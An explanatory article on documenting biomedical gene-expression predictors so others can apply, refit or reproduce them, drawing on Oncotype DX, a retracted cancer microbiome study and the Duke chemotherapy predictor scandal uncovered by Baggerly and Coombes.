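# What to publish so that others can rebuild a biomedical predictor

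## What it takes to rebuild a predictor

A biomedical predictor is a fixed procedure that turns measurements from a patient into a score or a class. The measurements may be blood values, features of a scan or, very often, the activity of genes in tissue. The output may be a risk from 0 to 100 or a label such as "likely to respond to this drug". Statisticians call a predictor that outputs a label a classifier. A few predictors already guide treatment. Oncotype DX, a commercial test for early breast cancer, combines the activity of 21 genes into a score for the risk that the cancer will return, and doctors use the score when deciding on chemotherapy.

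Anyone who wants to use, check or improve a published predictor has to rebuild it from the paper and its supplements. Rebuilding can mean computing the predictor's output for a new patient, deriving the predictor again from its original data, or reproducing the paper's reported results. Each of these requires different materials, and a paper can supply enough for one but far too little for another.

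### From tissue to a table of numbers

Cells use a gene by copying it into RNA, so the amount of RNA from a gene is a measure of how active the gene is. To measure this for thousands of genes at once, laboratories mainly use microarrays or RNA sequencing. A microarray is a small chip covered with short DNA probes. Each probe binds RNA from one gene, and a scanner records how brightly each spot glows. In RNA sequencing, a machine reads fragments of the RNA directly, without probes, and software counts the fragments that match each gene. Tests with few genes, such as Oncotype DX, often use RT-PCR instead, which repeatedly copies the RNA of chosen genes and records how many rounds it takes to reach a detectable amount. Genes with more RNA in the sample need fewer rounds.

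Whatever the machine, the result is a table with a row for each gene and a column for each patient. The raw numbers are hard to compare between patients because one tube may have held more RNA than another, or one batch of chips may have come out brighter. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) warns that the run date or the machine operator can often affect the measurements far more than the biology of interest. Researchers therefore normalise the table, adjusting the numbers to remove such technical differences. Normalisation is the largest part of preprocessing, which is everything researchers do to the raw measurements before computing a score.

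### Training sets, test sets and the AUC

Researchers build a predictor using data from patients whose outcomes they already know. They look for genes whose activity correlates with the outcome and fit a formula to them. But a study may measure 20,000 genes in 100 patients, so some genes will correlate with the outcome by chance. The Institute of Medicine committee noted that with so many more genes than patients, one can nearly always find a model that fits the data perfectly, even if the genes are unrelated to the outcome. Statisticians call this overfitting.

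Researchers usually split the patients into a training set, on which they build the predictor, and a test set, on which they measure its performance. They must not use the test set to choose the genes, the normalisation or the formula. When samples are scarce, they use cross-validation. They divide one set into parts, build the predictor on all parts but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

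Papers commonly report performance as the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Suppose three patients who responded to a drug have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four who did not respond have 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a cutpoint of 0.5 (the score at which the assigned class changes), the predictor correctly classifies two of the three responders and wrongly classifies one of the four non-responders. Each cutpoint gives a pair of rates like these, and the ROC curve plots the pairs for all cutpoints. The AUC is the share of all responder and non-responder pairs in which the responder has the higher score, with ties counting half. Here that is 11 of 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.92. Guessing gives about 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

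The AUC depends only on how the scores rank the patients. Subtracting 0.35 from all seven scores leaves it at 0.92, but only one patient then clears the cutpoint of 0.5. A reader can therefore match a published AUC with a rebuilt predictor that puts patients in the wrong class.

### The chain from raw data to class

Most predictors have the same five links:

raw data → preprocessing → selected inputs → score → class

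Oncotype DX is a good example because *A population-based study of tumor gene expression and risk of breast cancer* (Habel, Shak and colleagues, 2006) describes each step from raw data to risk class. The raw data are RT-PCR readings from preserved tumour tissue, three per gene. Preprocessing normalises each gene against the average of five reference genes, giving a scale from 0 to 15 on which one unit is roughly a doubling of RNA. The inputs are 16 cancer-related genes, which the developers chose from about 250 candidates using 447 training patients. A formula combines these into a score from 0 to 100. Scores below 18 are classed as low risk, 18 to 30 as intermediate, and 31 or above as high.

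The list of genes, which biologists call the signature, is one part of what others need to rebuild a predictor, and it is the part that papers tend to publish.

Logistic regression is the simplest scoring rule in wide use. It gives the probability P that a patient belongs to the class of interest, say responders:

P = exp(s) / (1 + exp(s)), where s = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

The x's are the patient's preprocessed inputs, the β's are weights estimated from the training set, and β₀ is the intercept. The rule assigns the patient to the class if P is greater than a cutpoint c. Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Making Complex Prediction Rules Applicable for Readers* that a reader needs only the fitted coefficients, including the intercept, to use such a rule on new data. But the reader must first preprocess the inputs correctly, which is the harder part.

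A made-up predictor with two genes shows the difficulty. Preprocessing takes each gene's expression on a logarithmic scale and subtracts its mean in the training set, which was 8.0 for gene A and 5.0 for gene B. The weights are 1.0 for A and −0.5 for B, the intercept is −0.4, and the cutpoint is 0.5. If a new patient has log-scale readings of 9.5 and 6.0, the inputs are 1.5 and 1.0, the score s is −0.4 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.6, and the probability P is 0.65. Because P is above the cutpoint, the predictor classifies the patient as a likely responder.

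If the paper described this step only as "we mean-centred the data", a reader at another hospital would naturally subtract the mean of the local patients, which for gene A is 9.2. The first input would drop to 0.3, s would become −0.6 and P would become 0.35, putting the same patient in the opposite class with the same genes and weights. The two training means are examples of frozen parameters, which are preprocessing values that the developers compute once on the training data and reuse unchanged on every new patient. Nobody can apply this predictor without them, even if the paper reports the weights accurately.

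Leaving out the intercept is a harder error to notice. Every patient's s rises by 0.4, so everyone whose predicted probability should be between 0.40 and 0.50 is wrongly classified as a responder. The order of the patients does not change, so the AUC stays the same.

### Apply, refit, reproduce

Applying a predictor means computing its output for a new patient. Refitting it means deriving it again from its training data. Reproducing a paper's reported results means obtaining them again from the same data.

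| Task | What the reader ends up with | Documents the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | A score and class for a new patient | Exact inputs, with identifiers and units; preprocessing steps with their frozen parameters; scoring rule; cutpoint |
| Refit | The predictor itself, derived afresh | Everything for applying, as the answer to check against; raw data and list of training samples; a label for each sample; steps for selecting inputs and tuning the model; random seed; code |
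| Reproduce | The paper's own figures, such as its AUC | Everything for applying; raw data and list of test samples; their outcomes; evaluation code. For cross-validated results, the refitting documents as well |

The random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It matters because some methods involve chance, such as the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each grown on a random selection of the data. Running the same code on the same patients with a different seed produces a somewhat different forest. A forest also can't be printed as a short column of weights, so its makers have to release either the trained model as a file or the data and code that generate it.

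Others need the finished predictor even if they plan to derive it again, because otherwise they have nothing to compare their result with. Boulesteix and colleagues rebuilt random forests from other groups' data and code, but for nearly all of them, they had no copy of the original forest. They compared error rates instead, and noted that matching error rates suggest the same predictor without proving it.

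Applying a predictor, refitting it and reproducing its published results require different materials. An online calculator lets any doctor apply a predictor, but nobody outside the team can refit it. A file containing the trained model lets researchers apply it but not refit it, and keeps the patients' records private. A team may instead release a table of normalised data and a script that computes the published AUC from it. Others can then reproduce the AUC in minutes, but they cannot score a new patient because the release omits the steps that convert raw readings to normalised values.

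### "Fully specified" and "locked down"

The Institute of Medicine, an advisory body in the United States, set up its committee after cancer researchers at Duke University had used faulty gene expression predictors to choose chemotherapy for patients in clinical trials. The committee used the term "fully specified computational procedure" for a predictor that a paper describes completely. Under its definition, every component step should be "completely formulated in writing": the data processing, the normalisation, the weights and parameters and other aspects of the model, and the formula or formulas that convert the data into a prediction.

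A list of genes does not meet this definition, as the committee explicitly stated. In the two-gene example, naming genes A and B leaves open the weights, the intercept and the way the data are centred, so the list fits an unlimited number of predictors that give different results for the same patient.

The committee wanted developers to lock a predictor down, which means recording it and no longer changing it. Developers have to do this before they try the predictor on independent samples. Otherwise they can adjust it, perhaps without meaning to, until it fits those samples too, and the samples are no longer independent. For methods that involve chance, locking down includes fixing a single random seed.

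The committee named the original Oncotype DX study as one that did this properly, because its researchers locked the model down and printed the full computation. But when a hospital laboratory in Cologne measured the same 21 genes in 32 patients with a different RT-PCR kit and applied the published formula, it found no correlation with the official scores (Schildgen, Warm and colleagues, 2019, *Oncotype DX Breast Cancer recurrence score resists inter-assay reproducibility*). The laboratory also sent tissue from two of the patients back to the company under new pseudonyms. The company returned the same scores as before, 4 and 28, while the laboratory's own assay gave 81 and 76.

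Inconsistent documentation explains part of the mismatch, but probably not all of it and maybe not most of it. In one published description of the normalisation, the reference genes' reading is subtracted from the target gene's, and in another it is the other way round. A low reading means more RNA, so swapping the order reverses the direction of every gene. The laboratory tried three published versions and none matched. In six samples, though, the kit detected none of the genes that mark cell division, which carry the heaviest weight in the formula, and better documentation can't supply those measurements. The committee's definition covers the computation, which starts from the measured values. For a reader with a different machine, how the laboratory produces those values is also part of the predictor.

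### Reproducing is not confirming

Someone with the data, the code and the description should get the same result, often to the last digit. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) calls this reproducibility, and uses replicability for getting consistent results in a new study with its own data. For a predictor, replication means trying the locked-down procedure on new patients. The Institute of Medicine committee put more trust in tests on new patients from several institutions than in tests on patients from one, because a predictor can fit patterns specific to one laboratory and fail elsewhere.

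Reproducing a result tests how well the work was recorded. It does not catch errors in the code or data, because rerunning the same code on the same data repeats them. A prominent case in cancer research shows how serious data errors can be.

In 2020 a team published in *Nature* a set of classifiers that identified cancer types from traces of microbial DNA in 17,625 samples. Most of the models were 95 to 100 percent accurate. *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the study's raw and normalised tables and found that the raw counts were far too high, mainly because the software had misclassified human DNA as bacterial. The study had counted an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* fragments in bladder cancer samples, where the reanalysis found 36.

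The normalisation caused a worse problem, because it in effect added the diagnosis to the data. One virus, Hepandensovirus, had a raw count of zero in all but one of the 17,625 samples, so its raw counts could not help to tell cancers apart. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of one rare cancer had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low. A classifier could use this difference to identify the cancer, and the virus became the most heavily weighted input for that cancer in one version of the models. Holding back part of the normalised table as a test set would not have exposed the fault, because the held-back samples contained the same artificial difference.

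The original team defended its conclusions in a further paper in February 2024. According to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), the journal's editors sent the dispute to expert reviewers, who found that the evidence no longer supported the affected conclusions, and the editors retracted the article that June with the agreement of all its authors. Open data let outsiders discover that the classifiers were wrong, but it also spread the error, because another group had downloaded the data as the starting point for its own predictor of cancer prognosis and drug response. In their *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin reported that they could not reproduce their original results after re-analysing their data with an updated pipeline, and were withdrawing that paper as well.

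## How missing details hid errors in the Duke chemotherapy predictors

The faulty predictors that prompted the Institute of Medicine's inquiry were built from public data. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) tests cancer drugs on the NCI-60, a panel of about 60 human cancer cell lines, which are tumour cells that laboratories keep growing in dishes. For every chemotherapy drug in use, the NCI publishes the dose that halves the growth of each line, known as the GI50. Microarray data for the same lines are also public. Potti, Dressman and colleagues (2006) combined the two kinds of data to build their predictors in *Genomic signatures to guide the use of chemotherapeutics*. Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins of Duke University led the team.

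For each of seven common drugs, the team chose the most sensitive and the most resistant cell lines and selected the genes whose activity differed most between them. From these genes they built a model that turned a microarray profile into a probability that the drug would work, and they applied it to data from patients' tumours. They reported that many of the signatures accurately predicted how patients responded, and that combining the single-drug predictions also predicted responses to drug combinations. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, record that the magazine *Discover* put the paper among the top genetics stories of the year and that 212 papers had cited it by August 2009.

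Several groups at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the method, so Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, who worked there, tried to reproduce the results to help them. They sent their first questions to Duke on 8 November 2006, 17 days after the paper appeared online. Finding out what the Duke team had done took them more than 1,500 hours, according to Coombes (2012), *The need for publicly verifiable and reproducible data and analyses*.

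### The first exchange of letters

A year later, the journal that had published the Duke paper printed objections from Coombes, Wang and Baggerly (2007). In *Microarrays*, they used the Duke team's software and lists of cell lines to regenerate the published heatmaps for six of the seven drugs. A heatmap is a grid with a row for each gene and a column for each sample, coloured by how active the gene is.

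Each probe set, the group of probes on a chip that measures one gene, has an identifier. The Duke gene lists gave the identifier one row away from the right one, such as 1881_at for 1882_at. Once the critics had undone the shift, they could match the lists exactly for only three drugs. For docetaxel, the software produced 31 of the 50 listed genes. Fourteen of the other 19 appeared in an earlier paper by Chang and colleagues as genes that separated responders from non-responders, and the Duke team had tested its docetaxel predictor on Chang's patients. Coombes later pointed out that the remaining five were the genes the Duke team had named when explaining the biology behind the signatures.

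The software compressed the selected genes into metagenes, which are weighted combinations of genes. The critics also objected that it computed the weights from the training and test samples together. When the critics kept the two sets apart, the predictions were no better than those from randomly chosen cell lines.

Potti and Nevins replied in the same correspondence. They admitted the one-row shift and other mistakes in assembling the gene lists, but said these did not affect their results, because "the models are defined by the training set, not by gene lists." They called the pooling of training and test samples entirely appropriate, arguing that it used no information about which patients had responded and that it corrected for differences between cell lines and tumours, much as standardising the data would.

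The argument about gene lists is valid but incomplete. A wrong list does not prove a wrong predictor, because the software read the data and never the printed list. But the list was what readers had, and anyone who built on it would have measured the wrong genes. The defence of pooling is also incomplete. Pooling need not leak the patients' outcomes into the model, but it changes the weights whenever the test samples change. In the rebuttal they posted within a week, MD Anderson's *Modifications to Irreproducibility of Chemopredictors* (2007), Baggerly and Coombes concluded that the Duke team therefore had no single model to apply to new patients. Nobody could finalize such a predictor before seeing the test set.

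By then the Duke team had posted more data, so the critics could check the docetaxel result. The paper reported correct predictions for 22 of 24 patients, but the critics got 17. The Duke files also gave 10 of the 24 patients the wrong status before any modelling began. One of the ten was missing, and the files listed another patient twice, once as sensitive and once as resistant. The revised gene lists contained new errors, apparently because someone had corrected the shift by hand.

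### Doxorubicin: matching a table without names

The 2009 paper mostly describes how Baggerly and Coombes worked out what the posted files contained. They had the most material for doxorubicin, also called Adriamycin. The Duke website had a table for this drug with 8,958 rows for genes and 144 columns for samples, of which 22 were training cell lines and 122 were patients with leukaemia. Each column was labelled sensitive or resistant, but the table did not name the genes or the samples.

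The numbers did not match NCI's public measurements either, because the Duke team had transformed them without describing how. After some experimenting, Baggerly and Coombes worked out the sequence:

1. Take the logarithm of every value.
2. For each gene, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, separately for the training and test samples.
3. Undo the logarithm.
4. Round to two decimals.

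Suppose a gene has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 on a base-2 logarithmic scale. A cell line with a raw reading of 1,024 has a logarithm of 10. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1, and raising 2 to that power gives 2.00. The result looks like an ordinary expression value, but a reader can't tell from it that the raw reading was 1,024.

The second step also shows that the preprocessing had no frozen parameters. It standardised the patients against one another, so a patient's values depended on who else was in the test set.

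Baggerly and Coombes processed the public data with the same four steps, using the 22 cell lines they had already linked to the published doxorubicin heatmap. They then correlated every row of the Duke table with each of the 12,558 rows in the public table, more than 112 million pairs. Two different genes will hardly ever rise and fall together to the second decimal across 22 cell lines, so a perfect correlation identifies the gene. They found a perfect match for all 8,958 Duke rows, which also confirmed which cell line each training column held.

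The restored cell line names revealed that the training labels in the file were reversed. The "sensitive" group included NCI/ADR-RES, whose name ends in an abbreviation for "Adriamycin-resistant".

To check whether the 122 patients were distinct, Baggerly and Coombes correlated the data columns with one another and looked for pairs with correlations above 0.9999, which had to be the same sample. Only 84 patients were distinct. Sixty appeared once, 14 twice, six three times and four four times. One patient who appeared four times was labeled sensitive in one column and resistant in the other three.

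The labels were also in doubt because the Duke team had reported 23 sensitive and 99 resistant patients, while the leukaemia study by Holleman and colleagues that supplied the data had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. The critics raised this in 2007, and Potti and Nevins answered that the labels were accurate. In August 2008 they reported in a correction that 27 of the 122 samples were replicates, and they replaced the table with a list of 95 sample identifiers.

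Readers can trace a sample to its source more directly from an identifier than from a column of transformed numbers. Baggerly and Coombes found that the new list still had only 80 distinct samples. Fifteen were listed twice, and six of those were labelled both sensitive and resistant. Not counting those six, the Duke team had marked 29 patients as resistant whom Holleman and colleagues, who ran the original study, would class as sensitive. Another ten marked resistant were intermediate by the original study's rules. A different cutoff between sensitive and resistant could not explain the difference, because the drug measurements of the two Duke groups overlapped.

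If the labels are reversed, a predictor that scores well on the test set assigns doxorubicin to the patients it will not help. The error remained after two published corrections.

### Cisplatin: searching for the cell lines behind a heatmap

In 2007 the Duke group extended the method to two more drugs, cisplatin and pemetrexed, in a paper by Hsu and colleagues. For cisplatin they used a different panel of 30 cell lines, which Györffy and colleagues had measured. The published signature had 45 genes, and the heatmap showed nine resistant and six sensitive lines without naming them.

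Baggerly and Coombes plotted the listed genes across all 30 lines and saw no pattern. Remembering the earlier mistake, they moved every gene down one row, and the lines split into two clear groups of ten and seven.

That was a good guess at the lines behind the published figure, but they wanted an exact match. Each of the 30 lines could be resistant, sensitive or unused, which gives about 206 trillion combinations, far too many to try, so they searched in small steps. They ran the Duke software on their guess, and it selected 30 of the shifted genes. Then they tried all 60 ways of changing the status of one line, kept the change that raised this number most, and repeated the process. Dropping the line SKOV-3 raised the number to 36, dropping SKMel-13 raised it to 41, and no other single change raised it further. The search ended with nine resistant and six sensitive lines, from which the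 software drew a heatmap identical to the published one.

After the correction, 41 of the 45 genes matched. The other four were two probe sets for ERCC1, one for ERCC4 and one for FANCM, all DNA repair genes. Cisplatin works by damaging DNA, and Hsu and colleagues had singled out the DNA repair genes as a reason to believe in the signature. The software did not select these four probe sets. It could not have selected the one for FANCM or one of the two for ERCC1, because they are not on the type of chip that Györffy and colleagues used. They are on a companion chip. ERCC1 and ERCC4 had also appeared without explanation in the earlier lists for docetaxel, paclitaxel and doxorubicin.

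Nobody outside Duke could explain how the genes that a biologist would find most persuasive got into the signature, but they had not come from the data.

For pemetrexed, the same search recovered all 85 genes and the exact heatmap, again after a one-row shift. But when the critics looked up NCI's drug measurements for the cell lines, they found that the lines the Duke team had called sensitive were resistant, and vice versa.

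The reversals were common. Baggerly and Coombes collected 12 sources from the Duke group's papers and website that identified the cell lines for ten drugs, and found at least one reversal for every drug they could check more than once. In the original paper, the heatmaps for paclitaxel, doxorubicin and fluorouracil all had the sensitive and resistant labels reversed. The paper still reported better-than-even predictions for each drug, although a predictor based on a real signal should fail when its labels are reversed.

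A 2009 paper by Augustine and colleagues on another drug, temozolomide, had a heatmap identical to the one for cisplatin, though its text described 15 cell lines from the NCI-60. The paper's gene list did not fit the cisplatin signature. The journal then published a corrected heatmap with 150 genes and ten cell lines, but the text still described 45 genes and 15 cell lines.

### Three rules for combining drugs

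Most cancer patients receive several drugs at once, so the Duke group had to combine the separate probabilities for each drug into one. The original paper did this for TFAC, which consists of paclitaxel (Taxol), fluorouracil, doxorubicin (Adriamycin) and cyclophosphamide. Its methods section referred readers to a theorem in the work of William Feller, who wrote a standard probability textbook. In 2007 Bonnefoi and colleagues, including Potti and Nevins, published what they called a validation in breast cancer patients on two other regimens, TET and FEC. TET combines docetaxel (Taxotere) and epirubicin, and FEC combines fluorouracil, epirubicin and cyclophosphamide. They suggested that using their predictors to choose between the regimens could have raised the response rate from 44 to 70 percent.

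Neither paper stated a formula. Baggerly and Coombes found the TFAC rule in the cells of a posted Excel file and worked out the other two from the single-drug and combined scores. The three rules differ. The table gives each one, with its result when every drug has a probability of 0.5. The last column has the standard formula for the chance that at least one of several independent events occurs, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, applied to the same drugs. E is epirubicin, T docetaxel, F fluorouracil and C cyclophosphamide.

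| Regimen | Rule that Baggerly and Coombes inferred | Result at 0.5 | Standard formula at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFAC | the sum of the four probabilities, minus the product of all four | 1.94, before rescaling | 0.94 |
| TET | the larger of P(E) and P(T) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| FEC | ⅝ × [P(F) + P(E) + P(C)] − ¼ | 0.69 | 0.88 |

The TFAC rule looks like a garbled version of the standard formula. For two drugs, the standard formula is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, the sum minus the product. For four drugs, it also needs terms for every pair and every triple. If all four probabilities are 0.5, the sum is 2.00. Subtracting 1.50 for the six pairs, adding 0.50 for the four triples and subtracting 0.06 for the product of all four gives 0.94. The Duke rule kept only the sum and the product of all four, so it gave probabilities above 1.

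The Duke group rescaled the patients' raw values, setting the highest to 1 and the lowest to 0 and placing the rest in proportion between them. A patient with a raw value of 1.6, in a group that ranges from 1.2 to 2.0, therefore gets 0.5. If the lowest value were 1.5 instead, the same patient would get 0.2. The rule can rank the patients in a group, but it can't score a single new patient.

The FEC rule takes the plain average of the three probabilities and rescales it so that 0.13 becomes 0 and 0.67 becomes 1. It sets lower averages to 0 and higher ones to 1. The rescaling barely affects the AUC, but it moves many patients across any fixed cutpoint.

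The choice of rule can also change how patients rank. Suppose one patient has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 for the two TET drugs, and another has 0.6 for both. The larger-value rule ranks the first patient higher, at 0.7 against 0.6, but the standard formula ranks the second higher, at 0.84 against 0.73. The standard formula assumes that responses to the drugs are independent, but a tumour that resists one drug may well resist others. A team could reasonably choose another rule for that reason, but it would have to say which. Baggerly and Coombes noted that, with three different rules, it was not clear which one the study had validated.

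### Cyclophosphamide: 0.943 against 0.348

The best single predictor in the Bonnefoi study was for cyclophosphamide in the FEC patients, with an AUC of 0.943. Statisticians in Lausanne, who had drawn the study's ROC curves, gave Baggerly and Coombes the table of predictions that Duke had supplied. Baggerly and Coombes reproduced the published curve exactly from that table. When they tried to refit the predictor and compute the predictions themselves from the microarray data and the published gene list, they got an AUC of 0.348.

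Their figure is approximate because they had to translate the gene list between two types of chip and rewrite part of the Duke software, but those changes probably don't explain the gap. An AUC of 0.348 is worse than guessing, and even if the labels had been reversed, flipping the scores would raise it only to 0.652.

The cyclophosphamide signature was also doubtful on biological grounds. As a prodrug, cyclophosphamide does nothing until the body processes it, so it has no direct effect on cells in a dish. NCI's data accordingly showed no difference in response between "sensitive" and "resistant" lines. The lines the Duke group listed for cyclophosphamide did differ in their response to pemetrexed, and they were a subset of those used for the pemetrexed signature. Running the Duke software on them did not produce the published cyclophosphamide genes.

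The same study had a design fault that the paper did not mention. The date stamps in the raw microarray files show that the laboratory ran all the FEC samples before any of the TET samples, and it used a different scanner for the TET samples. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from the drugs or from the scanner, and the claim of 70 percent depends on which it was.

### The trials and Duke's review

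In June 2009 Baggerly and Coombes learned that Duke was already using the predictors to choose treatment for patients. Three trials had opened in 2007 and 2008. One used the docetaxel and doxorubicin predictors in breast cancer, another used the cisplatin predictor in advanced lung cancer, and the third used the pemetrexed and vinorelbine predictors in early lung cancer. The Institute of Medicine committee found no published test of the cisplatin predictor on lung tumours and no sign that anyone had published the vinorelbine predictor. In March 2008, five months after the pemetrexed trial opened, Potti wrote in a grant application that it was probably premature to use that predictor to sort patients.

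Baggerly (2026), in *Rigor and Reproducibility*, puts the number of patients in the trials at 117. The Institute of Medicine's table, based on figures that a Duke official supplied in July 2010, lists 56, 47 and 24 patients, for a total of 127.

The *Journal of Clinical Oncology* had rejected a letter about the cisplatin paper, and *Nature Medicine* and *Lancet Oncology* had each rejected a letter in 2008. The *Nature Medicine* letter was a follow-up by Baggerly and Coombes, again titled *Microarrays*, that set out the docetaxel and doxorubicin errors in three pages. So Baggerly and Coombes sent their case studies to a statistics journal, which accepted them within two weeks, in September 2009. NCI had meanwhile noticed discrepancies in a proposal for another trial with the same predictors and contacted Duke. In October the university suspended the three trials and asked two outside statisticians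 to review the methods.

While the review was under way, the Duke team posted new data for cisplatin, including the 59 ovarian tumours on which it had validated the predictor. Baggerly compared the tumour data with the public source. Forty-three tumours had the wrong sample label, and the other 16 matched nothing because the gene labels were scrambled. He sent a report to Duke on 9 November. Nevins asked the university to keep it from the reviewers, and its leaders agreed, fearing that the report might bias the review.

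The reviewers concluded that the approach was "viable and likely to succeed", but they also wrote that they could not find a description of the statistical methods detailed enough to replicate the findings independently. They believed that none of the trials used the pemetrexed predictor, though one did. Based on their report, Duke restarted the trials in early 2010. Duke declined to give Baggerly the report, calling it confidential. He and Coombes read it that spring, after NCI released it under the Freedom of Information Act.

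### Collapse, retractions and the federal finding

In April 2010, NCI discovered that it was partly paying for the cisplatin trial, and it used its funding role to demand the data and code. It could not reproduce the cisplatin results, and in June it told Duke to produce the original raw data. On 16 July, *The Cancer Letter* reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. Within days, 31 statisticians and bioinformatics experts wrote to NCI's director, and Duke suspended the trials again. Coombes called the scholarship claim scientifically irrelevant but said it brought the scrutiny that three years of letters had not.

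William Barry, a Duke statistician, checked the cisplatin validation data against its source and found that the drug measurements NCI had received differed from the true ones. The predictor showed a significant association with the altered values but not with the correct ones. Duke terminated the trials that November, and Potti resigned. The *Journal of Clinical Oncology* retracted the cisplatin paper the same month, and *Nature Medicine* withdrew the original 2006 paper in January 2011. Its authors wrote that they had been unable to reproduce crucial validation experiments, as Duke Chronicle's *Withdrawal of 2006 paper marks second retraction* (2011) reported. A press release quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Journal retracts paper based on withdrawn work* (2011) gave the cause as errors in the patients' response labels. *Lancet Oncology* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* had also retracted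 papers by March. Patients sued from September 2011, and Duke settled the last of the suits in 2015.

The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in research supported by the US Public Health Service, closed its case in the same year. Its *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) states that Potti altered data sets to make predictors look more accurate. In a manuscript he submitted to a journal, he reversed the responder status of 24 of 133 patients for the doxorubicin predictor. He also switched the recurrence status of 46 of 89 samples for a lung cancer predictor and changed values in the cisplatin data that went to NCI in 2010. In a grant application, he claimed that 6 of 33 patients had responded to a drug, when the study had enrolled only four and none had responded. The Office also found that nine published papers, including the three at the centre of this case,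 reported false data because Potti had disregarded accepted scientific methods.

Potti signed a settlement in which he neither admitted nor denied the findings and agreed to five years of supervision if he returned to federally supported research. The notice covers only Potti and does not mention the shifted gene lists or the duplicated leukaemia samples, so it does not settle whether those were accidents. The critics had written in their 2007 letter that they did not believe any of the errors were intentional.

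### What poor documentation caused and what it concealed

Baggerly and Coombes carried out the whole procedure without the known errors, and their predictions from the cell lines were no better than chance. Poor documentation caused neither this failure nor Potti's alteration of data.

Missing details probably contributed to the simpler mistakes. The Duke software took the groups as 0 and 1 rather than as "sensitive" and "resistant", and a column of zeros and ones does not show whether someone has swapped them. If the team worked from the posted doxorubicin table, which had no sample names, it could not easily have seen that it was counting patients up to four times. Somebody also evidently matched gene identifiers to data by position, which left the gene lists off by one row. Such record-keeping failures inside the laboratory can cause errors before anyone writes a methods section.

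The gaps in what was published certainly hid mistakes and prolonged the argument about them. Potti and Nevins could answer that the critics had not followed their methods, and while the methods were missing, nobody could prove otherwise. Almost three years passed between the first report of errors and the first suspension of the trials. NCI moved much faster once it had data and code. It asked for those behind the group's lung cancer predictor in November 2009, and by February it had finished a re-evaluation that found the model unstable. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of having the code, because NCI had leverage that Baggerly and Coombes, two statisticians in Houston, lacked, and by then it knew what to look for. Baggerly and Coombes released their own analysis with data and scripts, and they report in *Reproducibility of Chemopredictors from Cell Lines* (2009) that rerunning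 all of it on a laptop takes about seven and a half minutes.

Code alone would not have exposed the altered labels. The 133 patients were part of a breast cancer trial at MD Anderson, with 34 responders and 99 non-responders. Of the 24 reversed labels, 12 went in each direction, so the totals did not change. Rerunning a complete script on the altered file would have reproduced the published result, and checking the totals against the original trial would have shown no discrepancy. Catching the change required comparing the labels with the trial data patient by patient, which requires sample identifiers. Coombes concluded that compulsory release of code and data would not have prevented the problems at Duke, though critics might have found them earlier and others could have confirmed them more easily.

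## Publishing the inputs and the scoring rule

Baggerly and Coombes could undo the one-row shift in the Duke gene lists because the lists gave probe-set identifiers such as 1881_at, each of which belongs to exactly one row of the chip's data file. The shift would have been much harder to trace in a list of plain gene names. Readers who aren't looking for errors also need the identifiers to find each input in their own data before they can run the predictor.

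### The input table

An input table should have one row per input, in a plain text file that a program can read. Here is one for a made-up predictor of drug response that uses two genes.

| Gene ID | Symbol | Probe | Unit | Higher value points to | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGNC:1152 | POPDC1 | P-20417 | log₂ expression minus 7.0 | response | 0.8 |
| HGNC:15873 | ADISSP | P-03388 | log₂ expression minus 5.5 | no response | −0.5 |
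| (intercept) | | | | | −2.0 |

The file also needs a line with the platform (the make and model of the chip, or the sequencing method) and the annotation version. The annotation links probes or RNA fragments to genes. Its publishers revise it, so the same probe can be assigned to a different gene a few years later.

The unit matters because each weight is an amount per unit of its input. If a reader takes natural logarithms where the developers used base 2, a POPDC1 reading whose base-2 logarithm is 9 becomes 6.24, and subtracting 7.0 gives an input of −0.76 instead of 2. Some papers print odds ratios instead of weights. A weight of 0.8 has an odds ratio of exp(0.8), or 2.23, and a weight of −0.5 has one of 0.61. Both odds ratios are positive, so a reader who mistakes them for weights will count the second gene in favour of response.

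The direction column repeats the information in the weight's sign as a check. Readers can't tell from a weight alone whether the developers coded responders as 1 or as 0, and at Duke reversed labels went unnoticed for years. The intercept has its own row so that nobody copies the weights without it.

A file like this stays usable as software changes. Boulesteix and colleagues remark that people will still be able to apply a logistic regression rule in 50 years, whatever software they have. A trained model saved by one version of one program may not remain usable that long, but developers have to publish models this way when they are too large to print.

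### Several probes for one gene

A microarray often carries several probe sets for the same gene. They bind different stretches of its RNA and can give quite different readings, so a list of gene names leaves the reader to decide which probe set to use.

Researchers have computed the 21-gene breast cancer score from microarray data in different ways. *Prognostic Discrimination Using a 70-Gene Signature* looked up the genes by symbol and kept a single probe set for each. *Evaluation of the 12-Gene Molecular Score and the 21-Gene Recurrence Score* averaged all the probes for a gene. Both choices are reasonable, but they produce different predictors. Suppose POPDC1 had two probe sets that read 9 and 6 in the same patient. With a weight of 0.8, switching from one to the other changes the sum by 2.4, enough to raise a probability of 0.29 to 0.82.

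### Names that change

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) approves one symbol for each human gene and changes symbols that turn out to be misleading or uninformative. POPDC1 used to be BVES, for "blood vessel epicardial substance", until the committee decided that the name gave a false idea of where the gene is active. ADISSP used to be C20orf27, a placeholder meaning roughly "unexplained stretch 27 on chromosome 20". Seal, Braschi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Genenames.org* that a gene's HGNC ID stays the same when its symbol changes, so they recommend that databases track genes by ID.

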